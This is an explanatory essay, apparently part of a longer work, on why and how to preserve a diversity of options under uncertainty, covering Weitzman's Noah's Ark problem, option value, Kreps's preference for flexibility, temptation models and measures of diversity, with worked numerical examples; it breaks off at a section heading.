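# Preserving a Diversity of Values and Designs Under Uncertainty

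## What does it mean to preserve diversity under uncertainty?

Preserving diversity under uncertainty means keeping several different options because nobody yet knows which will turn out best. An option is anything that people can keep or give up, such as a species, a crop, a fuel for power stations or a line of research. In AI, it may be a value specification, which is a statement in words, code or training data of what a system should aim at. It may also be a model design, meaning the architecture, training method and resulting weights that distinguish one model from another. Keeping an option usually takes resources, so most work on the subject concerns which options are worth keeping, and when.

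Much of the argument developed in conservation. In the 1970s, biologists alarmed by extinctions began to claim that the loss of variety mattered beyond the loss of any particular plant or animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* quotes the botanist H. H. Iltis, who argued in 1972 for saving a wide range of species and ecosystems because people will never know for certain which organisms will be useful. Energy planners and research funders have since made similar arguments about fuels and projects. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) surveyed these fields and found that people in all of them expect much the same benefits from diversity: flexibility, resilience, innovation, and some protection against lock-in, where one option persists because leaving it has become too difficult or impossible.

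He also notes that deliberate diversification puts resources into options that look worse than the favourite, raises transaction costs, and gives up some standardisation and economies of scale. People sometimes praise a single technology as "diverse" when they favour it for other reasons, although only a whole set can be diverse.

### The decision problem

In *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman uses a simple model to examine how best to preserve diversity on a limited budget. Noah knows that a flood is coming, but his ark has a capacity *B*, too small for all *n* species. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) reprints, *B* represents the total conservation budget, and boarding does not guarantee a species' survival. It raises the species' survival probability, the chance that it still exists at a given later date.

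Noah therefore needs to know how much room each species takes up, how far boarding improves its chances, and, hardest of all, what any given set of survivors would be worth. *What to Preserve* (Weitzman, 1993) points out that the problem is ill defined until somebody specifies a diversity function, a rule that assigns each set of options a number for how varied it is. The paper keeps that number separate from direct benefits. People who want to save the whooping crane often have its beauty in mind, which is a good reason, but it would be just as good if the world held a dozen similar birds. A planner can add the direct benefits to the value of diversity afterwards.

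Unlike ordinary budgeting, preserving diversity involves some choices that are impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. Extinction is the standard example. Biotechnologists may make it somewhat less final, but Livermore (2024) notes in *Valuing Diversity* that they may never manage to rebuild a lost genome and may have to settle for a new species that resembles the old one. If Noah keeps a species this year, he can still drop it next year, but if he drops it this year, he can't get it back. He also doesn't know which species his descendants will want. If he did, he could board those and know what he was losing by letting the others drown. Even without knowing, he could guess now and correct the guess later if he could easily reverse every choice.

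### Three kinds of uncertainty

Sometimes nobody knows which option works best. A funder considering three approaches to the same disease faces this uncertainty, and trials reduce it.

It may also be unclear which options will survive. Weitzman's example is the crane family, which has fifteen species in the wild. He put the chance of extinction in the wild within fifty years at 1% for the sandhill crane and 35% for both the whooping crane and the Siberian crane. The whooping crane was at risk because its one wild flock had only about 150 birds, though that was up from sixteen in 1941 and the flock migrated between well-protected areas in Canada and the United States. The Siberian crane had about 2,500 birds, but its numbers were falling, and its migration of more than 5,000 miles crossed countries that protected it much less. These percentages are best guesses that Weitzman compiled after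 talking to crane specialists, without a population model. The example still shows that whether an option will survive is a separate question from how good it is, because an option can disappear even if everyone agrees it is excellent.

Finally, people may not know which standard of value is correct. Someone could predict exactly what each option will do and still be unsure whether the result would be good. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, reports an argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. On their view, most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may later be recognized as real advances, as the views of the first abolitionists of slavery were. More trials do not remove uncertainty about the standard the way they remove doubts about a medicine, because a trial measures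 options against a standard the experimenters already hold.

Economists of biodiversity draw a related distinction between uncertainty about supply (whether the ecosystem will keep delivering) and uncertainty about demand (what people will want from it). Demand differs from the standard of value, though the two are easy to confuse. Our descendants may want different things than we do, and they may also want the wrong things. A planner who is certain that satisfying future wants is the right aim, but doesn't know what those wants will be, is still asking which option will best achieve that aim.

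### Four reasons for keeping several options

One reason to preserve diversity is to be able to choose later, after learning more. Economists call the gain over having to choose now "option value" and have formulas for it. The International Union for Conservation of Nature made the basic case in 1980 that species that seem dispensable may turn out to yield important products such as medicines. *Option Value, Substitutable Species* (2016) argues that a species has option value even if something else could do its job, because people were still lucky to have had the option and an estimate of the species' usefulness has to count that.

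The philosopher Donald Maier has attacked this reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that option value in economics applies to a particular resource, and that calculating it requires estimates of how reliable the stock is, how averse people are to risk and what they would pay. General appeals to variety provide none of these estimates. The biodiversity researcher Faith replies that variety is already a benefit today because it maintains possible, unanticipated benefits for future generations. This gives anyone who cares about their descendants a reason to put some weight on variety, but it doesn't establish how much. Maier's demand for numbers seems fair when the budget is tight, because planners who can't preserve everything need to know how much weight to give variety.

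Insurance is a different reason to preserve diversity, and it requires no learning. Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane's wing. Passengers want all the rivets in place because nobody knows how many can pop before the wing fails. Spare options help when one option stops working and another can take over its job. They help much less under a common shock, a single event that destroys or disables several options at once.

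People may also keep several options to raise the chance that at least one is right. This differs from insurance, which protects something that already works, because nobody yet knows whether any of the candidates works. Suppose that each of two experimental treatments has a 40% chance of success and that their successes are independent. Funding one gives a 40% chance of a cure. Funding both gives 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%. If the second treatment is a copy of the first, the chance stays at 40%. Bailey and Nguyen's case for moral exploration has the same structure, except that a mistaken moral vision can do harm while its holders try it out. Exploration also has option value if society later recognises and adopts the sound vision, so more than one of these reasons may support a single policy.

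The remaining reason is to value variety for its own sake, which would apply even to someone who knew everything about the future. Livermore isolates this reason with a thought experiment called Copied Colonies. A society is sending out ships of frozen embryos to found colonies around distant stars. Under the Identical Plan, it splits one set of a million embryos into many identical sets, which costs less and allows a large number of colonies. Under the Unique Plan, each ship carries a genetically unique population, and there are fewer ships. The Unique Plan provides insurance, because a hazard that ruins one population may spare another. To remove that advantage, Livermore stipulates that the extra colonies more than make up for the extra risk and that the colonists do not mind having near copies elsewhere, so the Identical Plan produces more total well-being. Anyone who still leans towards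 the Unique Plan is valuing variety itself.

### Why number is not diversity

The copied treatment raised the number of treatments without raising the chance of a cure, and copies can mislead anyone who measures diversity by counting. Stirling divides diversity into variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly the set is spread across them) and disparity (how different the types are from one another). Counting types measures only variety. Stirling observes that twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Similarly, an electricity system running equally on four sources (lignite, brown coal, oil and gas) is less diverse than one running equally on three (coal, nuclear and renewable energy). Disparity alone doesn't determine diversity either. If one of three very different fuels supplies 90% of the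 power, an even mix of three more similar fuels may reasonably count as more diverse.

Weitzman used a table of genetic distances between crane species, each roughly proportional to the mismatch between two species' DNA. Genetic distance is a form of dissimilarity, a number that expresses how different two options are. The Eurasian crane is at a distance of 7 from the hooded crane and 336 from the black crowned crane.

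| Pair kept | Number of species | Genetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasian and hooded | 2 | 7 |
| Eurasian and black crowned | 2 | 336 |

Counting species gives the two pairs equal weight, although the genetic distance within one pair is 48 times that within the other. A list of endangered species wouldn't distinguish them either, because the hooded crane and the black crowned crane had similar chances of extinction, 17% and 19%. If the Eurasian crane is safe, losing the hooded crane removes very little genetic variety.

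The right measure of difference depends on why someone wants to keep the options. Weitzman himself thinks it controversial to infer physical and behavioural differences from genetic ones. For insurance against drought, the measure should reflect whether the same drought would kill both species. Even distantly related species may be poor insurance for each other if they feed in the same wetland.

### Baum and Owe on the intrinsic value of diversity

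Something has intrinsic value when it is good in itself, apart from its relation to anything else. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) ask whether every kind of diversity has intrinsic value. Earlier writers had mostly considered biodiversity or the diversity of human groups. Baum and Owe attach the value to groups because a single frog is not diverse in the relevant sense. Diversity is a property of a frog and a human taken together, much as height is a property of one person. They then test their intuitions with three thought experiments.

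The space capsule thought experiment concerns small amounts of diversity. The universe is about to end, and humanity can send off one indestructible capsule holding three objects. Baum and Owe would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. That preference might rest on the objects' connection to human civilisation, much as people prize a hat because Napoleon wore it. So they replace the household goods with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", which are known only to differ from one another. They still prefer one of each, even when a random process, rather than a person, chooses the objects. They conclude with confidence that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases. They hesitate only about bad things. If the capsule had to hold three people in excruciating pain, they tentatively think it would be better for all three to suffer the same type of pain.

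For large amounts of diversity, Baum and Owe imagine a box that maximises the diversity of whatever goes into it and changes nothing else. The intuition that more of a good thing is better conflicts with the intuition that a moderate amount is best, since too much variety may look like a mess. They favour more diversity, partly because the preference for moderation may be influenced by the damage that too much diversity does in actual ecosystems and societies, which the box excludes by design. They add that this preference may be aesthetic, and that human minds cope badly with great complexity. They also find that the definition of diversity begins to matter at this scale. Given a hundred objects, they would choose 80 to 90 different types rather than a hundred, so that some types are more numerous than others and the whole has a richer pattern.

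In the cosmic genie thought experiment, a genie will rearrange the entire cosmos into whatever is morally best. If well-being is what matters, the best arrangement may be one very efficient pattern of matter repeated everywhere, with extremely little diversity. The two authors disagree about what to ask for. The first would maximise other values and use diversity only to break ties, while the second would give up a little well-being for more diversity, but not much. Both think diversity should not weigh heavily when other intrinsic values are at stake. They list this among their less certain findings, as they do their findings on the diversity of bad things and the best definition of diversity.

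Baum and Owe admit that all of this rests on intuition. They expect their intuitions to be common, but they did not survey anyone, and other philosophers who value diversity disagree about what makes it valuable. Livermore counts only the diversity of subjective experience, so on his view a capsule of blarghs and dombits has no value, however mixed. Schwitzgebel values diversity more broadly. He imagines a planet that nobody on Earth will ever see and hopes it is full of different creatures with different opinions, including ethical ones. A reader replied that if one answer to a moral dilemma is correct, it seems odd to hope that some people will get it wrong. Baum and Owe similarly note that people who are confident in their own moral views will see moral diversity as other people pursuing inferior ends.

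A person who shares none of these intuitions can still accept the other three reasons, because those treat diversity as a means. Baum and Owe compare it to a varied set of tools, which is valuable for the jobs it gets done. A utilitarian who thinks that only happiness matters can fund two different treatments, keep a spare crop in case the main one fails, and put off an irreversible choice until more is known, all for the sake of happiness. Even if she believes that exactly one moral standard is correct, she can want several to remain in use as long as she is unsure which one it is. But she cannot keep defending variety once the facts that made it useful are gone. In Copied Colonies, which stipulates that the risks are outweighed, she has to choose the Identical Plan. People who value diversity intrinsically also need the practical reasons to justify giving up much else for it, if they treat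 it only as a tiebreaker or give it little weight.

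## When is an option worth keeping open?

Economists have studied one of the practical reasons, option value, in particular detail. The idea began in 1964, when Burton Weisbrod considered services, such as parks, that people use rarely and unpredictably and that nobody can restart once they close. A park that can't cover its costs from entrance fees might shut, even though many people who didn't visit this year would have paid something to keep the chance of visiting later. Weisbrod called this "option demand" and argued that markets may fail to meet it. Krashinsky (1987) agrees that Weisbrod found something important but objects to his assumption that the owner could charge each visitor the most that the visitor would pay. The option to visit at that price is worth nothing, because the price equals the visitor's whole benefit. On Krashinsky's account, the market fails because real owners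 can't set such prices and because people can enjoy public goods without paying for them.

John Krutilla added irreversibility to the argument in 1967. Nine years earlier he had co-written a study of proposed dams in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States. The study included electricity, flood control and navigation, but left out the beauty of wilderness as something outside economics. He now argued that losing a landscape is a cost of developing it. A government can later reverse a decision to preserve a canyon, but not a decision to dam it. Krutilla also expected the case for preservation to grow stronger over time, because markets are good at finding substitutes for raw materials and sources of energy and much worse at replacing spectacular scenery.

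Economists then argued for years about whether option value was positive. Many attributed it to risk aversion and defined it as the most a person would pay now, whatever happens later, to keep the park available, minus the average benefit she expects from it. That difference can be positive or negative. If she would visit only in years when she is rich, a fixed payment hurts most in the poor years, when she stays at home, so she will pay less than her average benefit. If she would need the park most in poor years, when she can't afford to travel abroad, she may pay more.

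In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry identified a different gain, which comes from expecting to know more later. It is never negative and doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Arrow and Fisher named it "quasi-option value" to distinguish the two ideas, although many economists now call it option value.

### A model with two periods

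*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple version of the model. In each of two periods, a planner decides whether to preserve or develop a tract of land. Development is permanent, so if she develops in the first period, she has nothing left to decide in the second. She learns the second-period benefits only after making her first choice, but before making her second.

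In a made-up example, development brings a benefit of 3 in the first period and 6 in the second. Preservation brings nothing in the first period and either 14 or 2 in the second, with equal probability.

| First-period choice | Value if she learns nothing | Value if she learns before the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Preserve | 8 | (½ × 14) + (½ × 6) = 10 |

If she learns nothing, preserving the land throughout is worth 8 on average, and she does better to develop at once. If she expects to learn what preservation is worth, she can keep the land if the value turns out to be 14 and develop it if the value is only 2. That plan is worth 10, so she should leave the land alone for now. The quasi-option value is 10 − 8 = 2.

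The general result needs very little mathematics. Let P and D be the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and let E mean the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. A planner who chooses after learning expects E[max(P, D)]. A planner who chooses before learning expects max(E[P], E[D]). Whatever happens, the larger of P and D is at least as large as P, so its average is at least the average of P. The same goes for D. Therefore

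E[max(P, D)] ≥ max(E[P], E[D]).

Choosing after learning is better on average than choosing before, unless one choice is at least as good as the other in every possible case. In that situation, waiting to learn makes no difference to the average result. Planners have often ignored this by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages and then applying the ordinary rules. Fisher admits doing so himself.

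Fisher also compares quasi-option value with the value of waiting in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment. In their example, a firm can build a factory now, at a cost it will never recover, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The option to wait has a value much like that of a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher concludes that the two values are equivalent, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes them. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to somebody who has already decided to preserve, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving when learning will follow. In the planner's case, quasi-option value is 2, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is 10 − 9 = 1, because the planner gives up a development worth 9. Fisher's derivation cancels the other terms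 on each side, which works only if the planner would have left the land alone even without learning. For somebody deciding how much to pay to keep the land undeveloped, the relevant figure is 1.

### How good does the information have to be?

The planner above learned the exact truth. Most evidence is weaker, and it can be too weak to have any value at all.

Suppose exactly one of two options, A and B, is right, and A is right with probability 0.6. Choosing the right one is worth 10 and choosing the wrong one is worth nothing. Someone who has to commit now should pick A, which is worth 6 on average. If she can keep both and learn which is right before choosing, she gets 10 for certain. Keeping both is therefore worthwhile if doing so reduces the value she gets by less than 4.

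Now suppose she gets only a signal, such as a trial result, that points to the right option 70% of the time. If it points to A, she becomes more confident in A, but if it points to B, the probability that A is right falls to 39% and she should switch. By following the signal she is right 70% of the time, so her choice is worth 7, a gain of 1. If the signal is right only 55% of the time, a result in favour of B lowers the probability of A only to 55%, so she should still choose A. She gains nothing by waiting for this signal, because she picks A whatever the result.

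| How often the signal is right | Probability that A is right when the signal points to B | Value of the choice | Gain over committing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 6 | 0 |
| 70% | 39% | 7 | 1 |
| 85% | 21% | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 4 |

The weak signal changes her estimate of A, but information has value here only if it could change what she does. In this example, the signal would have to be right more than 60% of the time to do that. If she followed the 55% signal anyway, she would end up with 5.5, which is less than if she ignored it.

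The starting odds matter too. If A were right with probability 0.95, learning the whole truth would gain her only 0.5, because she would nearly always have chosen correctly without it. Keeping a second option is worth most when both options are about equally likely to be right and good evidence is coming.

### Kreps and the value of a menu

All of these calculations require a list of possibilities with probabilities attached. People often want flexibility without having such a list. They may know that something might change their minds without being able to say what. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied what such people must have in common. He looked at how people choose between what economists call menus, which are sets of items from which a person will later choose one.

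A person has a preference for flexibility, in Kreps's sense, if she thinks every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. She may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either of them alone. Somebody who knew exactly what she would want would never do that, because she would care only about the best item. Kreps added a consistency condition. If adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding those items still brings no gain after the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if she had a set of possible future tastes and valued each menu M by the formula

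V(M) = sum over tastes s of p(s) × max over x in M of u(x, s).

Here p(s) is the weight on taste s, and u(x, s) is how much she would enjoy item x if she turned out to have that taste. In words, she imagines each taste she might have, picks the best item for it, and averages the results.

For instance, a diner books a restaurant without knowing which of two equally likely moods she will be in. She would rate the dishes as follows.

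| Dish | First mood | Second mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Fish | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Pasta | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the restaurant serves only one dish, the diner wants it to be pasta. A menu of steak and fish is worth 9 to her, because she will order steak in the first mood and fish in the second. Adding pasta to that menu gains her nothing, since she wouldn't order it in either mood. The best single option is therefore not in the best pair, so choosing options by their individual scores can miss the best combination.

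Kreps's theorem doesn't supply the numbers that Maier demanded of conservationists. Sadowski (2009) notes in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that representations of this kind can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. An observer could explain the diner's choices equally well by giving the first mood a probability of 25% and doubling its scores, with an offsetting change to the second mood. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) made some progress in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by letting people choose among menus of lotteries. These choices provide enough extra information to pin down an essentially unique set of possible future tastes. Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, in which a person makes room for events that she can't describe. Nehring (1999) gave a simple proof of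 Kreps's theorem using conjugate Möbius inversion, a technique that also makes it possible to treat the weights on attributes in some measures of diversity as option values.

### Three conditions

Option value depends on irreversibility, on learning, and on willingness to act on the new information.

How irreversible a choice is depends on how much it would cost to undo. If the planner could restore developed land for 2, she could take the first-period benefit of 3, restore the land if preservation proved to be worth 14, and otherwise leave it developed. That plan is worth 3 + (½ × 12) + (½ × 6) = 12, compared with 10 for leaving the land alone. Waiting is better only if restoration costs more than 6. She may not know in advance whether restoration will work. If it would cost 2, she should develop now only if it has more than a one in three chance of working.

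These calculations treat development as all or nothing. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some conclusions about option value need to change when a planner can choose how much to develop.

The OECD points out that uncertainty and irreversibility change the rule for comparing costs and benefits only if the planner also has a chance to gather new information. If she will be just as ignorant next year, postponing an irreversible choice won't help her make a better one. Fisher adds that information, in turn, is useful only to somebody who is still free to respond to it. Trials can't settle moral questions the way they settle questions about medicines, so people who want to postpone decisions about humanity's values need some other reason to think that they will learn more than they would from the 55% signal.

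Even excellent information is useless if nobody acts on it. The formulas assume the planner will choose the best option once she knows which it is, but real organisations get used to their first choice, hire people who depend on it and explain away bad news. Suppose an organisation keeps both A and B and learns the truth but acts on it only half the time, otherwise sticking with A. Its choice is then worth (½ × 10) + (½ × 6) = 8, so keeping B gains it 2 rather than 4. An organisation that will never switch has already chosen A, and should admit this and save the cost of B.

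### The costs of waiting

Delay has a downside even when storage is free. For example, a patient who needs treatment this week can't wait for a better trial. Suppose the right choice between A and B loses 15% of its value each year. If it takes three years to learn which is right, waiting is worth 10 × 0.85³, or about 6.1, which is barely better than committing to A. If it takes four years, waiting is worth about 5.2, so the chooser should commit now.

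A planner who waits may also learn nothing. Fisher's planner learns just by waiting, but people can discover some facts only by experimenting. For example, farmers can't find out how a new crop does in a particular valley without planting it there. Planting a little of each variety may then be the best plan, because the farmers get information without committing the whole valley.

Often people can avoid most of the delay by using the current favourite and keeping the alternative in reserve. *Optimal management of biodiversity preservation* models a farmer who grows two varieties whose values change unpredictably. The farmer sells only the more valuable one and pays to maintain the other in case it becomes more valuable. The best policy is to keep the reserve variety until its value drops below a certain fraction of the other's, then abandon it. When upkeep falls from 50% to 30% of the reserve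 variety's value, the share of situations in which the farmer should abandon it falls from about 50% to 34%. Keeping both varieties is also worthwhile in more situations when their values are more volatile, because the less valuable one has a better chance of overtaking the other. These percentages come from illustrative settings, not a study of farms.

Irreversibility can also count against waiting. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. Its example is specialised equipment, such as a fishing fleet, that owners can't readily put to another use. Similarly, a city that builds an expensive treatment plant to save a lake can't recover the money if the lake turns out to be in no danger, but if it waits, it may lose the lake. The city has to compare the two losses and ask which of them it will soon know more about. A general rule of avoiding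 irreversible steps won't settle the matter, because either choice may be irreversible.

### Temptation

The extra options discussed so far required only time and upkeep, and a person who didn't want one could ignore it. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) model people who are worse off just because an unwanted option is available. In their example, a person prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger when she thinks about it in the morning, but she knows that she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She may therefore choose a vegetarian restaurant over one that serves both. Under Kreps's conditions she would never do this, because the larger menu contains everything in the smaller one.

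Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu M by

U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y).

The function u gives her ranking when she can commit in advance, and v measures how tempting each item is. If the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3, then the vegetarian meal alone is worth 10 and the hamburger alone is worth 4. With both on the menu, she still orders the vegetarian meal, since 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but the effort of resisting the hamburger reduces the menu's value by 3, to 7. If the hamburger's temptation rises to 8, she orders it, and the menu with both is worth 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

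A central assumption, which they call set betweenness, is that a combination of two menus is no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. They acknowledge plausible exceptions. Temptations may add up, so that somebody who could resist cake or crisps separately gives in when faced with both, and the combined menu is worse than either. *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), questions whether the assumption is the right way to identify the effects of temptation. Their 2001 framework for menus of lotteries already allowed a person to want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others. That seems closer to ordinary life, where somebody might want a choice of restaurants but no cigarettes in the house.

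The case for keeping options open therefore depends on which options they are. Temptation is a reason to remove particular items, but not to reduce a menu to one item when the others tempt nobody.

### When later choosers may choose worse

The person who keeps an option open is often not the one who will use it. A government that chooses not to develop a canyon leaves the decision to its successors, who may be wiser and better informed, or careless or corrupt.

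Simple incompetence among later choosers is the easier problem to measure. Suppose they will pick the right option between A and B with probability r. Keeping both options is then worth 10r, which beats committing to A only if r is above 0.6. If later choosers tossed a coin, keeping both would be worth 5, and today's chooser would do better to commit to A.

Keeping every option open is harder to justify when one of them is dangerous. Suppose there is also an option C that does 20 units of harm, and that later choosers always pick C when they go wrong. Keeping all three options then beats committing to A only if 10r − 20(1 − r) is more than 6, which requires r above about 0.87. Dropping C lowers the threshold back to 0.6 and still lets competent successors choose between A and B.

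Successors may also be competent but want the wrong things. In a limiting case of Gul and Pesendorfer's model, "overwhelming temptation", a person always picks the most tempting item but judges the result by her original ranking. The same formula can describe two generations, with the earlier one judging by its ranking, u, and the later one choosing by its own, v. On that description, leaving a choice open can help the earlier generation only if its descendants happen to choose something it also ranks highly.

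Kreps's formula values the same situation in the opposite way, because it evaluates each choice by the tastes people have when they make it. Suppose people today would keep a forest and their descendants will clear it. If the descendants have learned something, or have different needs that deserve equal respect, the freedom to clear the forest was a benefit. If their values have become worse, it was a harm, even though they cut down the same trees. Option value alone therefore can't determine how much freedom to leave them. People today also have to judge whether a change in values would be an improvement, a neutral change or a corruption.

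Gul and Pesendorfer compare their model with Robert Strotz's 1955 model, which describes a person as a series of selves whose preferences change. When temptation is overwhelming, the two models predict the same behaviour but differ about welfare. In Strotz's model, removing an option is never a clear-cut improvement, because it frustrates a later self who wanted it. Gul and Pesendorfer's person has the same preferences throughout, so she is clearly better off without the temptation. Generations seem more like Strotz's selves, since descendants are different people with interests of their own. Somebody who restricts their options for the sake of better outcomes has to defend her standard as the right one. If she wanted to keep options open because she was unsure of that standard, she can't also treat every departure from it as a mistake.

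Krutilla's asymmetry between preserving and developing means that any later government can permanently destroy a preserved canyon by damming it. If each government has a 10% chance of building the dam by mistake, the canyon has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five governments. Strict legal protection would lower that risk, but it would also obstruct a later government that had learned of a good reason to build.

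## How can the diversity of a set be measured?

The simplest measure of a set's diversity is the number of things in it, but as Stirling's twenty kinds of beetle showed, counting ignores how different those things are. Each addition raises the count by one, even if it closely resembles something already in the set. In *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) imagine a new left-wing party in a country with five existing parties, of which one is in the centre and the other four are either all on the right or all on the left. The count rises to six in both cases, but voters gain much more choice if there was no left-wing party before.

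Pattanaik and Xu had earlier suggested measuring diversity by the smallest number of groups a set can be sorted into, where everything in a group must be similar to everything else in it. If the centre party is dissimilar to both sides, the new party raises the number of groups from two to three where the left was empty, and leaves it at two where the left was crowded. This is an improvement, but it treats any two things as either similar or dissimilar, with no degrees in between, so if an ant and a bee are dissimilar, they count as just as diverse as an ant and a fern.

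Another shortcut is to score each option separately and add up the scores, but this can undervalue variety. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, cite Thomas Aquinas's warning that an angel is more valuable than a stone, but two angels may not be more valuable than an angel and a stone. Scoring options by how unusual they are doesn't fix this. Eiswerth and Haney proposed adding up each species' average distance from all the others. Suppose species 1 and 2 are 4 apart, species 3 and 4 are 2 apart, and every other pair is 5 apart. Species 1 and 2 each average about 4.7 from the others, while species 3 and 4 each average 4. A planner with room for two species would therefore keep 1 and 2, even though 1 and 3 are further apart. Solow and Polasky (1994), in *Measuring biological diversity*, explain that the averages include distances to species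 that the planner is about to lose.

### Weitzman's recursion

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, calculates the value of a set from the distances between its members, using the formula

V(S) = max over i in S of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)].

Here d(i, S without i) is the distance from option i to the nearest other option in S. The formula is recursive, so to calculate the value of a set of three options, a planner first calculates the value of each pair, which requires the value of each option alone.

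Suppose A and B are similar varieties of wheat, at a distance of 1 from each other, and C is a variety of rice, at a distance of 4 from both. Each variety alone is worth 5.

| Varieties kept | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Assumed | 5 |
| A and B | 5 + 1 | 6 |
| A and C | 5 + 4 | 9 |
| B and C | 5 + 4 | 9 |
| A, B and C | See below | 10 |

To value all three, the planner sets each aside in turn. If she sets A aside, the other two are worth 9 and A is 1 away from B, for a total of 10. If she sets B aside, the total is also 9 + 1 = 10. If she sets C aside, A and B are worth 6 and C is 4 away from them, for a total of 10. The largest total is 10, so V = 10.

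If A disappeared, the value would fall from 10 to 9, and if C disappeared, it would fall to 6. The distinctiveness of A, meaning the diversity that the set would lose without it, is therefore 1, and the distinctiveness of C is 4. These losses don't add up, because losing both A and B would reduce the value by 5, although losing either alone would reduce it by only 1.

All three totals were equal in this example, so taking the largest made no difference, but it usually does. Suppose option Y is 3 away from both X and Z, which are 5 away from each other. If a planner starts with Y and adds the others one at a time, counting each one's distance to the nearest option she already has, she adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the value of the first option. If she starts with X and then adds Z and Y, she adds 5 + 3 = 8. A measure must give the set a single value, and Weitzman uses the larger one.

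He showed that the order is irrelevant only when the distances are ultrametric, meaning that the two largest distances among any three options are equal. The wheat and rice meet this condition, because their two largest distances are both 4. Species on an evolutionary tree can meet it too, but Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, see no reason why genetic distances should.

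For a large set, the recursion requires working through a great many subsets. Bossert and colleagues describe a shortcut that gives the same ranking of sets. The planner finds the option with the closest neighbour, breaking ties by comparing the next-closest neighbours, and writes down the distance to the closest one. She then removes that option and repeats until one is left. In their example with four options, she writes down 1, 2 and 4, which add up to a diversity of 7 if a single option has no diversity.

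Weitzman's measure has some odd properties when the distances aren't ultrametric. Solow and Polasky point out that for three options, it depends only on the largest and smallest distances. If X and Y were 5 apart instead of 3, the total for X, Y and Z would still be 8, even though one pair had become more different and no pair had become more similar. An option can also add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Adding X to Y alone adds 3, but adding X to Y and Z adds 5, raising the total from 3 to 8.

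### Counting attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from what the options have in common. An attribute is a feature that some options share and others lack, and its weight says how much its presence matters. The value of a set is

v(S) = sum of the weights of all attributes that at least one member of S has.

Each attribute counts once, no matter how many members of the set have it. *Diversity*, by Nehring and Puppe, uses the example of whales and rhinoceroses, which are mammals, and sharks, which are not. If being a mammal is the only attribute any of them share, the value of a whale and a shark together is the sum of their separate values. The value of a whale and a rhinoceros together is less than the sum of theirs by the weight of "mammal".

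The following weights reproduce every value in the wheat and rice example.

| Varieties with the attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A and B | 3 |
| C only | 4 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

A's attributes are worth 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and C's are worth 4 + 1 = 5. A and B together are worth 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6, while A and C together are worth 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 9. All three are worth 10. Removing A from the full set loses only the attribute that neither B nor C has, which has a weight of 1, while removing C loses an attribute with a weight of 4.

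These are the only weights that work. Losing both A and B reduces diversity by 5, of which A's own attribute accounts for 1 and B's for 1, so the remaining 3 must belong to something that A and B share and C lacks. Conjugate Möbius inversion extends this subtraction to sets of any size. Nehring and Puppe use a shorter rule when the attributes are nested, as in a biological classification, where all whales are mammals and all mammals are vertebrates. The weight of an attribute is the shortest distance from a member of the group that has it to anything outside the group, minus the longest distance from that member to anything inside the group. For the two wheats, that is 4 − 1 = 3.

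The subtraction can also show that no attributes could explain a set of values. Suppose X, Y and Z are each worth 5 alone, and Weitzman's value for all three is 13. Losing X and Z together reduces that value by 8, but losing either one alone reduces it by 5. So X and Z would need to share an attribute with a weight of 8 − 5 − 5 = −2, but in Nehring and Puppe's model no attribute can reduce diversity.

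Distances don't always contain enough information to calculate the weights. Nehring and Puppe show this with options that differ in four yes-or-no characteristics. Suppose the options are crop varieties and the characteristics are tolerance of drought, flood, frost and salt. A farmer has one variety that tolerates none of them, one that tolerates frost and salt, and one that tolerates drought and frost. She can add a variety that tolerates flood and frost or one that tolerates drought and salt. Whichever she picks, every pair in her collection will differ in exactly two characteristics, so any measure that uses only distances gives both collections the same value. But if she picks the second, none of her varieties will tolerate flood.

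### Attributes as future needs

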